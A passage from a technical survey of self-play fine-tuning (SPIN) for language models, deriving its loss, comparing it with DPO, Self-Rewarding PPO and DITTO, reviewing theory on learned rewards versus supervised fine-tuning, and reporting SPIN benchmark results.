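$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\; y'\sim \pi_t}\left[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\right], \qquad \ell(z)=\log\left(1+e^{-z}\right).$$

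Since $\ell(z)$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the pairwise loss that Chi and colleagues use for their separate discriminator. The score that minimizes this loss is again the log density ratio, $\log\big(p(y\mid x)/\pi_t(y\mid x)\big)$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Next, the opponent has to improve. The ideal new opponent writes responses that the main player scores highly, without moving too far from the old one:

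$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[f(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the price of the KL penalty, elsewhere written $\beta$. The solution has the usual form,

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(f(x,y)/\lambda\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With a separate discriminator, the developer would now use reinforcement learning to approach $\hat\pi$. Chen and colleagues solve the formula for the score instead:

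$$f(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the main player's loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Chen and colleagues can therefore drop it and require the main player's score to have the form

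$$f_\theta(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the log-ratio reward. It is positive when the current policy gives a response a higher probability than the checkpoint did, and negative when the probability is lower. With $\lambda = 0.1$, doubling a response's probability gives it a reward of about 0.07.

Putting this score into the main player's loss gives the SPIN loss:

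$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\; y'\sim \pi_t}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The parameters that best separate the targets from the checkpoint's responses are now also the parameters of the new opponent, so a single minimisation is enough.

A round of SPIN consists of three steps:

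1. Save the policy as the checkpoint $\pi_t$ and sample a response from it for every prompt in the dataset.
2. Pair each sampled response with the target response to the same prompt, and train the policy on the SPIN loss while the checkpoint stays fixed.
3. Begin the next round from the trained policy.

All the sampling happens before the training, so the generated responses are on-policy only at the start of a round.

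Chen and colleagues ran four rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 50,000 prompts. From the second round on, they also reused the responses generated for the previous round, which doubled the number of pairs. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) point out that this reuse, which the formal algorithm omits, makes the opponent in the released code an even mixture of the last two checkpoints. From their own tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, they concluded that SPIN needs the mixture.

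### The same formula as DPO, with different data

The SPIN loss closely resembles an earlier one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), wanted to train on human preferences without fitting a reward model or running reinforcement learning. They solved the KL-penalised objective for the reward, as Chen and colleagues later did, and put the result into the formula for how people choose between two responses. Let $h_\theta(y)$ stand for the log ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the DPO loss is

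$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

DPO's loss becomes SPIN's when $y_w$ is the target response, $y_l$ is the checkpoint's response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the checkpoint. SPIN replaces the reference model and generates new responses every round, whereas DPO normally keeps the same reference model and set of comparisons throughout training. SPIN's derivation also allows other convex, decreasing losses, but it resembles DPO only with the logistic loss.

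The larger difference is that DPO's score reflects how strongly people prefer one response to another, while SPIN's reflects how under-represented a response is in the checkpoint's output compared with the target writers' responses. Suppose people who compared replies to "Is the museum open on Mondays?" liked a plain "No." best. DPO would make that reply more probable, but SPIN would make it less probable if the checkpoint gave it 70% of the time and the target writers only 50%.

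Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that some generated responses are as good as the targets or better, so treating the target as the winner misleads training. The objection is fair if the goal is quality, but SPIN needs no assumption about which response is better when the goal is only to match the target distribution, because its labels record where each response came from.

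Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to a log-ratio reward for some policy. The form of the score therefore excludes no reward function in principle, but in practice the network must be able to represent the corresponding policy. A separate discriminator could learn to recognise a well-constructed plot even if the policy could not yet write one, whereas SPIN can express that judgment only by changing the probabilities of tokens.

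The gradient shows what the loss does to the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(f_\theta(x,y')-f_\theta(x,y)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each update makes the target more probable and the generated response less probable. The first factor is a weight that is large when the generated response scores higher than the target. At the start of a round, the policy and the checkpoint are identical, so every score is 0 and every weight is ½. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$ over a policy's own responses is zero, so the first update of a round is, on average, an SFT update multiplied by $\lambda/2$. SPIN differs from SFT only after the policy has moved away from the checkpoint, or when the gradients from a limited sample of generated responses don't average to exactly zero.

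Some later work uses the name SPIN for a method without target responses. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide for users of a reinforcement learning library, the model generates several answers to a maths problem, and the method uses a rule to pick a better and a worse one for the DPO loss. Its results are therefore evidence about learning from verifiers rather than from written examples.

### What Chen and colleagues proved

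Theorem 5.2 concerns where SPIN can stop. It assumes that the loss $\ell$ is convex, never increases and has a negative slope at zero, and that some parameters reproduce the target distribution exactly. If the checkpoint already matches the target, keeping its parameters minimises the loss for every $\lambda$. If it does not, other parameters give a lower loss for at least one $\lambda$.

The first half follows from symmetry. When the target and generated responses come from the same distribution, any two responses are equally likely to appear in either order. A score gap of $z$ in one order becomes $-z$ in the other, and $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is at least $2\ell(0)$ for a convex loss. Giving every response the same score therefore minimizes the main player's loss. For the second half, Chen and colleagues show that, when $\lambda$ is small enough, moving the model directly to the target distribution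 gives a lower loss than leaving it unchanged.

So the target is a resting point, but this does not guarantee that SPIN reaches it. Theorem 5.4 describes the path. It assumes the logistic loss, training that finds the exact minimum of the loss in each round, and a network that can represent the resulting policy. That policy is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

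Training raises the probability of replies that the checkpoint produces too rarely, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes the change larger. With $\lambda = 1$, the checkpoint's probabilities cancel and one round reaches the target.

### When exact rounds converge

Whether SPIN converges to the target depends on $\lambda$. This follows from Theorem 5.4 by a short calculation that Chen and colleagues do not include in their paper. They conclude that SPIN naturally converges to the target.

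Let $e_t(y) = \log\big(\pi_t(y)/p(y)\big)$ be the error in a reply's log-probability after $t$ rounds. Taking logarithms in the theorem and subtracting $\log p(y)$ gives

$$e_{t+1}(y) = \left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)e_t(y) + c_t,$$

where $c_t$ comes from rescaling the probabilities and is the same for every reply. It cancels when one compares two replies $a$ and $b$:

$$e_{t+1}(a)-e_{t+1}(b) = \left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)\big(e_t(a)-e_t(b)\big).$$

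Each exact round therefore multiplies every gap between two replies' errors by $1-1/\lambda$. If all the gaps are zero, the policy matches the target, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. If the policy and the target give every reply some probability, the gaps shrink to zero only if $1-1/\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, so $\lambda$ must exceed ½.

In the museum example, the target probabilities of "No.", "Not on Mondays." and "No, try Tuesday." are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy's starting probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

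| $\lambda$ | Gap multiplied by | After one exact round | After two exact rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.664, 0.220, 0.116 | 0.633, 0.236, 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.605, 0.250, 0.145 | 0.553, 0.276, 0.171 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.296, 0.373, 0.331 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.0002, 0.101, 0.899 | Almost always "No." |

With $\lambda = 2$, the first round ends at the same compromise that a refitted discriminator reaches with $\beta = 1$. Training with the refitted discriminator would stay there because its reference model never changes, but SPIN's next round starts from the new checkpoint and halves the remaining gaps. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy overshoots by exactly as much as it was off before, returns to its starting point in the second round, and would keep alternating forever. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it swings from one extreme to the other.

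Chopin, Crucinio and Korba (2023) provide a partial check in *A connection between Tempering and Entropic Mirror Descent*, which studies methods for sampling from complicated distributions. One of their update rules is the formula in Theorem 5.4 with a step size of $1/\lambda$. They prove that the KL divergence to the target shrinks toward zero when the step size is below 1, which means $\lambda$ is above 1. Their result does not cover $\lambda$ between ½ and 1, where the policy overshoots in every round but by less each time.

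### Why real runs do not blow up

Chen and colleagues call this parameter $\beta$ and set it to 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5.0 for the last, according to the appendix to the SPIN paper. The model's average benchmark score rose in every round. If the first three rounds had been exact, each would have multiplied the gaps by −9, or by −729 in all, and the model would have been useless.

This is probably because no round came close to the exact solution. Every round starts from the checkpoint, where all the log ratios are zero, and lasts only two passes over the data. At 64 pairs per update, that is about 1,600 updates in the first round and 3,100 in each later one. The peak learning rate is also small, $5\times10^{-7}$ at first and $10^{-7}$ in the last two rounds. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss itself does little to limit how far the model moves. A target has to become about 22,000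 times more probable relative to the generated response before the score gap reaches 1, and even then the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.27.

A rough calculation shows how much stopping early can matter. Suppose a round covers the same share $s$ of the log-probability distance to the exact solution for every reply. The gaps are then multiplied by $1-s/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, covering 5% of the distance would halve the gaps, covering 10% would close them, and covering more than 20% would make them larger than before. Real training does not move all replies by the same share, so these figures only illustrate the effect. But they suggest that the learning rate and the number of updates matter at least as much as $\lambda$ in setting the size of SPIN's steps.

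Longer training does not necessarily bring the exact solution closer, because Theorem 5.4 averages over the whole target distribution, while a real dataset has only one target and a few generated responses for each prompt. A flexible enough network can keep pushing the loss on these pairs towards zero by making the generated responses less and less probable, so the loss has no minimum. When Chen and colleagues trained for more epochs in the first round, the benchmark average rose a little and then levelled off, perhaps because the policy already separated most pairs by a wide margin and the gradients had become small.

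The mixed opponent probably helps too. When half its responses come from each of the last two checkpoints, the same kind of calculation shows that small errors still die out only if $\lambda$ exceeds ½, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ they grow about 2.2-fold per round instead of 9-fold.

Chen and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 5.0 in the last round because they thought the model was close to converging. They take the small gain in that round as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But a larger $\lambda$ and a low learning rate keep the update small whether or not the model has converged, so the small gain is weak evidence of convergence.

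As a further safeguard, Alami and colleagues tried a second KL penalty that keeps the policy near the original model, the one from before the first round. In the loss, this replaces the reference model with a blend of the previous checkpoint and the original model. If every round were solved exactly, training would then settle at a compromise between the target and the original model instead of at the target.

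### Rewards without a limit

Li and colleagues, like Zeng and colleagues, treat SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation, the family that includes GAIL. They prove that a general version of the method with a linear loss comes within the order of $R^2/\sqrt{K}$ of equilibrium after $K$ rounds, where $R$ is the largest reward the discriminator can give. The proof assumes that the policy can reproduce the target and that the true reward lies within the limit $R$.

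Two features of SPIN weaken this guarantee. The log-ratio reward has no upper limit, so $R$ can be arbitrarily large. The guarantee also applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, while developers use the last one. The museum example with $\lambda = 0.5$ shows how much the two can differ, although it uses the logistic loss. The policy keeps alternating between (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.296, 0.373, 0.331), but the average of the two, (0.498, 0.286, 0.216), is close to the target.

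In a SPIN training run by Li and colleagues, the size of the gradient collapsed from about 10,000 to about 0.0001. This can happen because the weight in the gradient falls to 0.007 when the score gap reaches 5 and to 0.00005 when it reaches 10. To fix this, they use a squared loss that pulls the log-ratio reward toward a fixed positive number for target responses and a fixed negative number for generated ones. Other researchers have changed the loss for similar reasons. *SPACE* (2025) scores target and generated responses independently instead of by their gap, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) adds comparisons with earlier rounds and drops the reference model from the reward.

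### Self-Rewarding PPO: a frozen log ratio

SPIN never uses the log ratio to score new responses. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, do. They first fine-tune a pretrained model on target responses with ordinary SFT and then freeze both versions. The reward for any response is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(y\mid x)}.$$

They then train the SFT model further on this reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Training is on-policy. Because the reward can score any response, training can use prompts that have no target response, whereas SPIN needs a target for every prompt.

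The idea comes from *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), which looks for a reward under which the policy learned by imitation is already optimal. With a KL penalty of 1 toward the pretrained model, the log ratio has this property, since $\pi_{\text{pre}}\times(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{pre}}) = \pi_{\text{SFT}}$. Reinforcement learning would then leave the SFT model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use a penalty of 0.2 or 0.5. If the reference model is the SFT model, as is usual, the best policy is

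$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This policy goes further in the direction SFT moved the model. In the museum example, suppose SFT took the model from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 all the way to the target. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy would then be 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46, and with $\beta = 0.2$ it would be 0.01, 0.26 and 0.73. The method thus moves a model away from a target it has already matched. It makes more sense if SFT moved the model in the right direction but not far enough. As with any frozen discriminator, nothing in the reward pulls the policy back once it has gone past the target.

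Using the log ratio as a reward also requires it to be meaningful for unfamiliar responses. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* requires the imitating policy to agree with the original policy outside the training data, so that the reward there is zero. Ordinary SFT does not ensure this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward generalises less well if the SFT model has overfitted or the pretrained model is weak.

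In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 326,000 examples from 11 sources as targets, written partly by people and partly by models, and took the prompts for PPO from another dataset. Mistral-7B averaged 29.96 over four benchmarks after SFT and 32.43 after PPO. Running SFT for six epochs instead of two lowered the SFT average to 24.22. One round of SPIN reached 28.29, which is below the 29.96 for SFT, although the paper says SPIN improves on SFT.

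The gains were uneven. Mistral's accuracy on grade-school maths problems barely changed, from 46.47% to 46.93%. Llama 3 8B's accuracy at following precise instructions rose from 28.42% to 41.49% on the looser of two measures, while PPO with a public reward model trained on preferences reached only 31.06%. But Llama's accuracy on graduate-level science questions, when it reasoned before answering, fell from 25.67% to 18.30%.

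Some of the improvement in chat may come from longer answers. Zhang and colleagues first gave every token its own log ratio as a reward, and the model's responses kept getting longer. Almost every token received a reward of zero or more. This is expected, since the average log ratio over the SFT model's own responses is a KL divergence, which is never negative. They stopped the runaway growth by adding up the log ratios and giving the total as a single reward at the end of the response. The sum is the same, however, so a longer response can still receive a higher reward.

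The chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, reports a plain win rate and a length-controlled one. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues added 9,000 targets written by GPT-4 to the SFT data. PPO then raised the plain win rate from 16.21% to 21.18% for Mistral and from 14.29% to 23.48% for Llama. The length-controlled rate fell slightly, from 22.63% to 21.73% for Mistral and from 19.72% to 19.20% for Llama. In the main experiments, both rates rose, so length does not fully explain the gains there.

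### DITTO: ranking the checkpoints

SPIN uses thousands of target responses. DITTO, introduced in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), is meant to adapt a model to one person's writing from fewer than ten. It gets more comparisons out of each target response by using responses from every checkpoint so far.

DITTO begins with a short run of SFT on the person's examples. It then samples several responses to each prompt from the current policy and adds them to a growing collection. DITTO assumes that the person's examples are the best texts in the collection and that responses from later checkpoints are better than those from earlier ones.

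In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair a target with a response from the latest checkpoint, 20% pair a target with a response from an older checkpoint, and 10% pair a later checkpoint's response with an earlier one's. DITTO trains the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss, samples new responses after some updates, and repeats the process.

The comparisons with older checkpoints keep the policy from returning to mistakes it has already stopped making. Comparisons between checkpoints give it more to learn from than a handful of texts it could memorise, but they assume that a later checkpoint is better than an earlier one. It is safer to assume that a person's own writing is better than the model's imitation of it. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that a later checkpoint may not be better, but report that their models tended to improve.

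Unlike SPIN, DITTO keeps the SFT model as its reference throughout, so the reward measures how far the policy has moved since SFT rather than since the last checkpoint. Considering only the comparisons with the latest checkpoint, exact training has the same fixed point as a refitted discriminator with a KL penalty. This fixed point is a compromise between the target and the SFT model, so DITTO stays close to the SFT model but does not match the target exactly.

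With so few examples, this seems to be a good trade. Shaikh and colleagues tested variants of DITTO on emails and blog posts by ten authors, with GPT-4 judging which of two texts sounded more like the author. The full method had a win rate of 70.1%. The rate fell to 68.1% without comparisons between checkpoints, to 63.6% without comparisons between targets and older checkpoints, and to 57.3% when all the model's responses came from the start of training. Updating the reference model in every round, as SPIN does, lowered it to 45.8%. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted once the reference model no longer held it near its starting point.

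## Theory on whether a learned reward can beat supervised fine-tuning

SFT and discriminator training use the same target responses. In the ideal case they also end at the same policy, because each minimises a divergence that is zero only when the policy matches the distribution those responses come from. It is therefore not obvious why the extra step of learning a reward should ever produce a better model.

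*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is puzzling that a learned reward could help, mainly for models trained on human preferences. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on a dataset can add information about where the data came from. Fitting a reward can therefore lose information in the examples but cannot add any. Sampling from the policy adds none either, because the samples show how the policy writes, not how people do.

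Classical statistics supports the same conclusion. SFT is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. When a model can represent the target exactly, maximum likelihood has the lowest large-sample error of any asymptotically unbiased method, as *Asymptotic Statistical Analysis of f-divergence GAN* (2022) points out. *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation* (2020) finds that adversarial training can do about as well if the discriminator can represent the ideal one. Under these conditions, training with a discriminator can at best match SFT.

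### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues proved that fitting a reward to preference comparisons and then finding the best policy for it, with a bonus for varied output, gives exactly the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly. The proof assumes that the set of rewards the developer could learn is exactly the set of response log-probabilities under policies the model could represent.

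A similar result holds for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, choose the reward parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi^*_{r_\theta}(y\mid x)\right], \qquad \pi^*_{r}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)\big).$$

The policy $\pi^*_r$ is optimal for the reward $r$ under a KL penalty with weight 1. In practice, training alternates between improving the policy on the current reward and updating the reward, much like a discriminator, to score target responses higher and the policy's own responses lower.

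Reward learning maximises the SFT objective for the policy that is optimal under the reward. Any policy $\pi$ is optimal under the reward $r = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the reward network can express these rewards for exactly the policies that the language model can represent, the best reward yields the same policy as SFT. A learned reward can therefore beat SFT only if the reward network corresponds to a different set of policies, or if training stops short of the optimum.

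SPIN can also reduce to SFT. Swamy and colleagues proved, for any class of models, that if SPIN uses a linear loss instead of its logistic one and draws every generated response from the current policy, its average update equals the SFT update at every step. The generated responses then contribute nothing on average, as in the first update of an ordinary SPIN round. Any systematic difference between SPIN and SFT therefore comes from SPIN's nonlinear loss and its use of responses from older checkpoints.

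### When the policy cannot match the target

SFT and the log-odds reward can produce different policies if no setting of the parameters reproduces the target. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, from target to policy, while training on the log-odds reward minimises the reverse KL divergence, from policy to target. Suppose a visitor asks the way to the museum and can get there by turning left and then right, or right and then left. Half the target writers describe the first route and half describe the second, but the policy is too simple to make the second turn depend on the first.

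| Policy | Correct directions | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks each turn at random | 50% | 0.69 | Infinite |
| Always "left, then right" | 100% | Infinite | 0.69 |

The random policy scores better under SFT, because the policy that always describes one correct route gives no probability to the other route, which half the writers describe. But half of the random policy's answers, such as "left, then left", send the visitor to the wrong place. The log-odds reward is higher for the policy that always describes one correct route. A real language model can easily keep two turns consistent, but it may have the same trouble with the plot of a long story.

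This argument does not apply to every discriminator reward. Jensen–Shannon and Vincze–Le Cam, the divergences associated with $-\log(1-D)$ and $D$, are symmetric, and under both, the two policies in the table are equally far from the target. A developer who wants the policy to concentrate on what it can do well therefore has a reason to use the log-odds reward, even though it is unbounded.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how far SFT can fall short of the best available policy in this situation. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_y\big(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{\pi(y)}\big)^2$, which runs from 0 to 2. In some problems, the best available policy has an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$, but SFT produces one with an error on the order of $H\varepsilon^2$ for responses of $H$ tokens. With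 $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and 1,000 tokens, SFT's error would be roughly 0.1 instead of 0.0001, and more data would not reduce it.

They also proved that a factor of $H$ is unavoidable in the worst case for methods that minimise a sum of losses over tokens. The proof uses a model that, unlike a real language model, has separate parameters for each position, and a target that the best policy misses by only $2^{-H}$.

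A method that compares whole responses can avoid the factor. Rohatgi and colleagues give the ρ-estimator as an example. It looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival, comparing the probabilities that the two policies give to complete target responses. They liken this contest to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, although the ρ-estimator needs no samples from the policy, and they consider it impractical to compute. For a simplified class of language models, they also proved that no efficient algorithm can do much better than SFT in the worst case, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

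So the target responses can contain information that SFT fails to use. A discriminator that scores whole responses avoids the limit on token-level losses, but nobody has shown that training with it recovers this information.

### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

On-policy training is often said to help because the policy practises in the situations that its own tokens lead to. The theory of plain imitation gives this argument less support than one might expect. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall in reward after training on $n$ examples is at most

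$$\frac{8R\,\log\big(2|\Pi|/\delta\big)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could choose from. The length of the response does not appear.

Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they face the same situations. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same on the learner's path as on the expert's, so training on the expert's path is enough to control it. Later mistakes cannot make the bound worse, because it already covers the case where one disagreement loses the entire reward.

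For experts who vary their choices, the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Foster and colleagues also proved that a learner cannot improve on these rates in general, even if it can question the expert during training.

The bound describes how errors scale but does not estimate their size. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 bits per parameter, it would guarantee nothing without over a trillion examples. Fine-tuning works with far fewer, presumably because it starts from a pretrained model and explores only a tiny part of the space of possible parameter settings.

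Length can also matter indirectly. Foster and colleagues trained small transformers to close sequences of brackets in the right order, and the imitator's error grew with sequence length. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

Interaction helps in some cases. In one constructed two-step task, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to repair at the second step. A learner that can ask the expert what to do after its own mistake needs only a few attempts. However, a discriminator's score provides no example of a repair, because it only indicates that the finished response does not resemble a target.

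Swamy and colleagues doubt that language models learn to recover from mistakes in this way, because a model cannot delete tokens it has already written. It could still write "wait, that's wrong" and start again. But people usually delete their false starts, so a discriminator trained on finished human text would probably penalise such a correction, unless the developer removes the model's reasoning before the discriminator scores the response.

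Swamy and colleagues tested whether more on-policy text helps when the reward model stays fixed. They nearly tripled the number of prompts for which the policy generated responses and the reward model ranked them, but the win rate barely changed.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, that a reward may be a simpler function than the policy that maximises it, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one. If neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, a developer can learn a good reward from too few examples to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

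They tested this on models trained to summarise posts. One version was trained with DPO directly on human comparisons. For the other, they fitted a reward model of the same size to the same comparisons, used it to score 25 sampled summaries per prompt, and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

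A reward model much smaller than the policy was also nearly as good as a policy-sized one at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. The advantage shrank to about one point when the summaries were only two words long, which made writing them hardly more complex than judging them. It vanished when quality was measured by word overlap with a particular reference summary, because a reward model must learn the reference to score that overlap, and learning the reference is enough to write it.

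These experiments support the explanation for preferences. Swamy and colleagues argue that it also applies to demonstrations, but that does not follow from the preference results alone. People's preferences between summaries may reflect a few simple criteria, whereas the ideal discriminator has to estimate $p(y)/\pi(y)$. This ratio depends on exactly how often people write each response, so the discriminator is as complex as the target distribution. A discriminator that has memorised the one target for each prompt also resembles the word-overlap measure, for which learning a reward brought no benefit.

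The argument therefore works best for a discriminator too limited to be ideal. The logistic regression of Wiliński and colleagues guarantees a simple reward because it has only 44 terms. But a simple reward is useful only if the simple differences between human and generated text are the ones the developer cares about. Length, for example, is a simple difference that the developer may not care about.

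The hypothesis also gives a reason to prefer a separate discriminator to a log-ratio reward. A score built from token probabilities has to account, at every token, for all the ways the response could continue, which makes it nearly as hard to learn as the policy. In the summarisation experiments, reward models of this form predicted held-out human choices less accurately than ordinary reward models, and including a reference model, as DPO and SPIN do, lowered accuracy further.

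*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses learning from demonstrations directly. It assumes that a question can have many correct answers, that a known, limited set of candidate rewards includes the true one, and that the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way. Maximum likelihood can then fail, because it fits which correct answers the demonstrator tends to give as well as what makes an answer correct. With ten correct answers per question, a demonstrator could use any of 1,023 sets of answers for each question, which gives about $10^{60}$ combinations for 20 questions.

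Their own method needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, because it only has to produce an answer as good as the demonstrator's, not match the target distribution. This result supports learning a reward from demonstrations, but not the standard discriminator, whose ideal solution is still the full target distribution.

Imperfect demonstrators limit even methods of this kind. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider a question with two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner allowed only one answer needs on the order of 10,000 examples to find out which is more common. A learner allowed two can return both, but someone else must then recognise the right one.

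### Many rewards fit the same examples

Even unlimited demonstrations do not determine a unique reward, because adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change which policy is best. Zeng and colleagues note that rewards learned from preferences have the same problem, and that fixing the reward of one reference action removes it.

The developer's assumptions about the writer matter more. Under the KL-penalised model, the reward that explains a target distribution $p$ is $\beta\log(p/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, so it depends on the reference policy and on $\beta$. In the museum example with $\beta = 1$, if the reference is the model's original policy, the rewards for "No.", "Not on Mondays." and "No, try Tuesday." are, up to a constant, −0.34, 0.41 and 0.69. If the reference instead gives all three replies equally often, the rewards are 0.41, −0.11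 and −0.51, which reverses the ranking even though the human replies are the same.

Each reward reproduces the human replies when paired with its own reference policy, so we cannot tell from the replies which reward people were pursuing. A developer who reuses the reward elsewhere, for example to choose the best of several drafts, will get different rankings depending on the reference policy, and neither ranking directly measures what people value.

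### Assumptions that fail in real training

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner and the expert the same network architecture to ensure that the learner could represent the expert. Nobody can do this for a human writer, so the results on policies that cannot match the target are probably more relevant when people wrote the responses.

Real training does not find exact optima, and this probably hurts discriminator training more than SFT. SFT minimises one loss, while discriminator training has to fit a classifier and improve the policy against it as both keep changing. SFT can also teach a response that the policy would almost never sample, but reinforcement learning makes a good response more probable only after the policy has produced it or something similar. This is a strong reason to run SFT first, even if a learned reward can improve the model afterwards.

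The shared optimum is defined for unlimited samples, and real datasets are far smaller. Swamy and colleagues expect the benefit of a simple reward to disappear with unlimited data, so a discriminator should help most when examples are scarce. However, a large discriminator can also memorise the examples most easily when there are few of them.

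## Benchmark experiments on self-play fine-tuning

The theory of SPIN concerns how closely the policy matches the target distribution, but the experiments mostly measure scores on standard tests, many of them multiple choice. A model can score higher on these tests without its responses becoming more like the targets, and some of the results suggest that this happened.

### The 2024 experiment

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version of the open model Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k. This dataset contains 200,000 of the about 1.4 million dialogues in UltraChat. For SPIN, they took 50,000 prompts and target responses from UltraChat200k, using only the first exchange of each dialogue.

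OpenAI's models had written these targets, and the starting model had already trained on them. The experiment therefore tests whether SPIN can get more out of a distillation dataset than SFT did. SPIN's training rounds need no outside judge, but they use target responses from stronger models, even though Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a way to improve a model without help from a stronger one such as GPT-4.

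Four rounds took about 36 hours on eight GPUs. The main measure was Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests. ARC has school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects. HellaSwag and Winogrande test common sense, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems. Only GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer.

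| Test | Start | One more epoch of SFT | DPO | SPIN, 2 rounds | SPIN, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60.41 | 57.76 | 63.65 | 65.19 | 65.87 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 44.39 | 55.19 | 55.17 | 54.90 |
| Winogrande | 74.19 | 75.77 | 72.61 | 72.30 | 73.72 |
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 25.85 | 33.43 | 35.78 | 38.97 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 81.69 | 84.44 | 84.96 | 85.54 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 57.89 | 58.52 | 59.34 | 59.99 |
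| Average | 58.14 | 57.23 | 61.31 | 62.12 | 63.16 |

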